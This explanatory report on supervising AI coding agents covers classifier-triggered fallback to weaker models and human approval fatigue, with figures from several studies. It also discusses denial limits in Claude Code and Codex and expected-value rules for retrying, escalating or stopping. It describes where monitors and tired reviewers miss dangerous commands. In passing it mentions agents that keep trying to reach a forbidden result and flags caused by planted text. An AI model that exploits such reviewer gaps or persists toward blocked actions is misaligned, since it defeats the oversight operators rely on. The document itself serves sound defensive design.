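Anthropic already diverts some requests away from its most capable public models, the Fable family. Classifiers check every request, and when one flags a request, for example about building hacking tools, a less capable Opus model usually answers instead. Anthropic intends the switch to be visible to the user. It blocks some requests with no fallback. In biology, Anthropic accepts that legitimate users will sometimes get the weaker model, because misuse of the stronger one could be catastrophic.

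Users who would rather have no answer than a worse one can turn off automatic switching to a weaker model in conversations with Opus 5. A flagged request then pauses the conversation. According to Anthropic, the user can edit the message and try again, or send it to a weaker model manually.

An operator can use its own tasks to estimate how many correct results it would lose. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of tasks, and that the main model would have finished 80% of these correctly and the weaker model 60%. Falling back to the weaker model then loses one correct result per 100 tasks (0.05 × 0.20), whereas discarding the flagged tasks loses four (0.05 × 0.80). These percentages are invented. The operator should measure the real ones, taking the success rates from flagged tasks, which may be harder than average.

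Anthropic's fallback to a less capable model is meant for users who ask for dangerous help, which that model is less able to provide. For an agent, a fallback is most useful when the operator distrusts the model itself. If planted text or a missing fact caused the flag, changing the model alone won't solve the problem.

### What people catch

Asking a person may be less safe than it seems, because people approved most dangerous commands in a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the usual text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and the command never ran.

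The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, when we would expect about 16 if the two had made their mistakes independently.

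Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and knew less about the code than its owner would. A developer protecting a live database might catch far more than 13.6%. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during the session, because the testers had just as little to lose at the beginning.

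Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

#### Fatigue in independent studies

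*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents in open-source projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Written comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

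The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the study did not measure the code's quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which looks more like fading attention.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

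If attention runs out, sending more actions to a person can make the system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who is perfect for the first C reviews and then becomes less reliable. The reliability of review number n is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With C = 25 and a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. This result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, so it is not evidence about real people, but it shows how an unnecessary prompt can do harm by using up attention needed for a later one.

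### How long a careful review takes

A proper review takes minutes, and people still make many mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge finished web tasks, half of which had wrong answers. With a standard display of the agent's steps, they averaged 233 seconds per task and were right 73% of the time. With a redesigned display, they averaged 221 seconds and were right 77% of the time.

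The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The redesign's small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. The redesign also raised people's average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

Programmers did no better with faulty code in *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026). A coding agent gave 36 participants some programs that passed the visible checks but broke one of the requirements. The participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. Tasks where they did so took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed the defect, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence in the program 4 or 5 out of 5, so an operator can't rely on reviewers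 to know when to look again.

A visible failure seems to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the result is still a reason to show the monitor's objection in the request itself rather than rely on a general warning at the start of the day.

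The wait for a reviewer can be much longer than the review. In the open-source projects that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between submitting a change and having it reviewed rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, which may reflect longer queues. An agent that stops at midnight faces a similar wait if nobody is on call.

#### Filtering before the review

A monitor can save a person time by removing bad outputs before the person reviews them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many outputs a person has to review for each acceptable one. The number is 1 divided by the share of passing outputs that are acceptable. That share is also the ceiling on resampling.

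If only one output in ten is acceptable, a person working without a monitor reviews ten outputs for each good one. A monitor with the error rates of Claude Code's classifier would reduce that to about 2.5. At four minutes per review, this saves the reviewer about half an hour for each good output.

Nie and colleagues tested a more elaborate filter on mathematical proofs. One model looks for possible errors, and a validator decides whether each is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. With the same low limit on false alarms, the filter reduced the number of invalid proofs needing human review by an average of 46% compared with having a model vote repeatedly on the whole proof. Training the validator increased the reduction to 57%.

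### Where to place the review

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Neither figure measures how much danger users catch. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests. Users who reject a plan are often just improving it, since Anthropic words that choice as "No, keep planning" and lets them say what to change.

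Even so, the gap suggests that people engage more with plans. A plan comes once per task, before the agent has done any work, and describes the intended result in words. A user can easily object to "delete all remote branches older than six months", but a command that matches branch names by a pattern takes more effort to understand, especially if it is the fortieth request of the day.

Reviewing the plan is not enough by itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but these arrangements did not help people to the same degree in stopping such an action once it had become visible.

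Operators should therefore also place a review just before actions that nobody can undo. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when an action would be hard to reverse.

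The request has to show the reviewer what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, doesn't show what the script contains. For the branch cleanup, a useful request would list the ten branches with their owners, give the monitor's reason for blocking the command and offer to delete the other nine.

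Yu and colleagues recommend that operators rotate reviewers and have someone else inspect a sample when one reviewer has approved a long run of changes.

### Limits on repeated denials

Retrying needs a limit, because an agent that has been blocked several times may be stuck or may be trying to do something it should not do. Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action in the prompt. Users can't change either limit.

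Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. At the denial rate in OpenAI's snapshot (7 in 720), 50 reviews would produce about half a denial on average, so ten is a strong sign that something is wrong. Because Codex counts only recent reviews, occasional false alarms don't add up over a long turn as they do over a Claude Code session.

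Three blocks in a row point to a persistent cause, such as a fact the monitor lacks or an agent that keeps trying to reach the same forbidden result. If false alarms were independent and occurred at 0.4% of checked calls, any given three calls would all be false alarms about once in 16 million. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier is missing context about the user's infrastructure. The person who takes over should look for the cause before deciding whether to allow the latest command.

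When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code ended the run at these limits if no user was present. Now the blocked action still doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. This saves whatever work the agent can finish without the action, but it also lets an unattended agent keep making attempts. Operators who want a person involved can connect a tool that forwards permission requests. For a firm stop, they have to count the denials in their own software and end the run.

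### Choosing between another try, a person and a stop

The operator can compare these choices by their expected value. Another try is worth

av − mH − c,

where a is the chance that it ends with an accepted good output, m the chance that it ends with an accepted bad one, v the value of the finished work, H the harm a bad output would do and c the redo cost.

For an agent whose outputs are acceptable half the time, and a checker with the error rates of Claude Code's classifier, the resampling formula gives a = 0.498 and m = 0.085. Suppose the work is worth $20 and another try costs $1 (all dollar values here are invented). If a bad output would do $100 of harm, the expected value of another try is 9.96 − 8.50 − 1 = $0.46. At $1,000 of harm, it is 9.96 − 85 − 1 = −$76.04. Another try breaks even at about $105 of harm.

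The same calculation applies to handing the task to a person. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attentive person finishes it correctly 95% of the time, causes the harm 1% of the time and costs $6. Handing over is then worth $12 when the harm costs $100 and $3 when it costs $1,000. Stopping is worth $0 if it leaves no damage behind.

The operator can also try once more and ask the person only if the monitor flags the new output. This happens with probability 1 − a − m, or 0.417 here, so if P is the value of handing over, the combination is worth

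av − mH − c + (1 − a − m)P.

| Harm from a bad output | Another try, then stop | Another try, then a person | A person immediately | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8.11 | $13.49 | $12.90 | $0 |
| $100 | $0.46 | $5.46 | $12.00 | $0 |
| $1,000 | −$76.04 | −$74.79 | $3.00 | $0 |
| $5,000 | −$416.04 | −$431.47 | −$37.00 | $0 |

With these numbers, the operator should try again first when the possible harm is small, go straight to a person when it is $100 or $1,000, and stop when it is $5,000. At $100, trying again is better than stopping but much worse than asking a person. If nobody is available, the operator should compare only the first and last columns.

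The operator should lower the estimate of a after a flag. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, one flag reduces the chance that the next output is acceptable from 50% to about 18%. Another try is then worth about −$11 at $100 of harm, and the break-even point drops to about $19. A retry that gives the agent a missing fact may raise the chance again, so the operator should estimate a from past retries of the same kind.

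How much a person helps depends just as much on how closely they pay attention. In this example, a command blocked after a flag is bad more than 99% of the time. A person who approved bad commands as often as Anthropic's testers did would let this one through in about 86% of cases. If the harm is $100, the expected loss is about $86. The testers had no warning that a monitor had objected, so a person who sees the objection may do much better. But if the operator expects the person to be tired and just click "approve", stopping is better.

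If the work loses half its value while it waits overnight for a person, handing it over at $1,000 of harm is worth 9.50 − 10 − 6 = −$6.50, and the operator should stop instead. But if stopping would leave a database half converted and cost $50 to repair, handing the work over would be better even at $5,000 of harm, where the expected loss is $37. An operator can avoid that situation by having the agent save its state and request approval for the whole step before each irreversible step.
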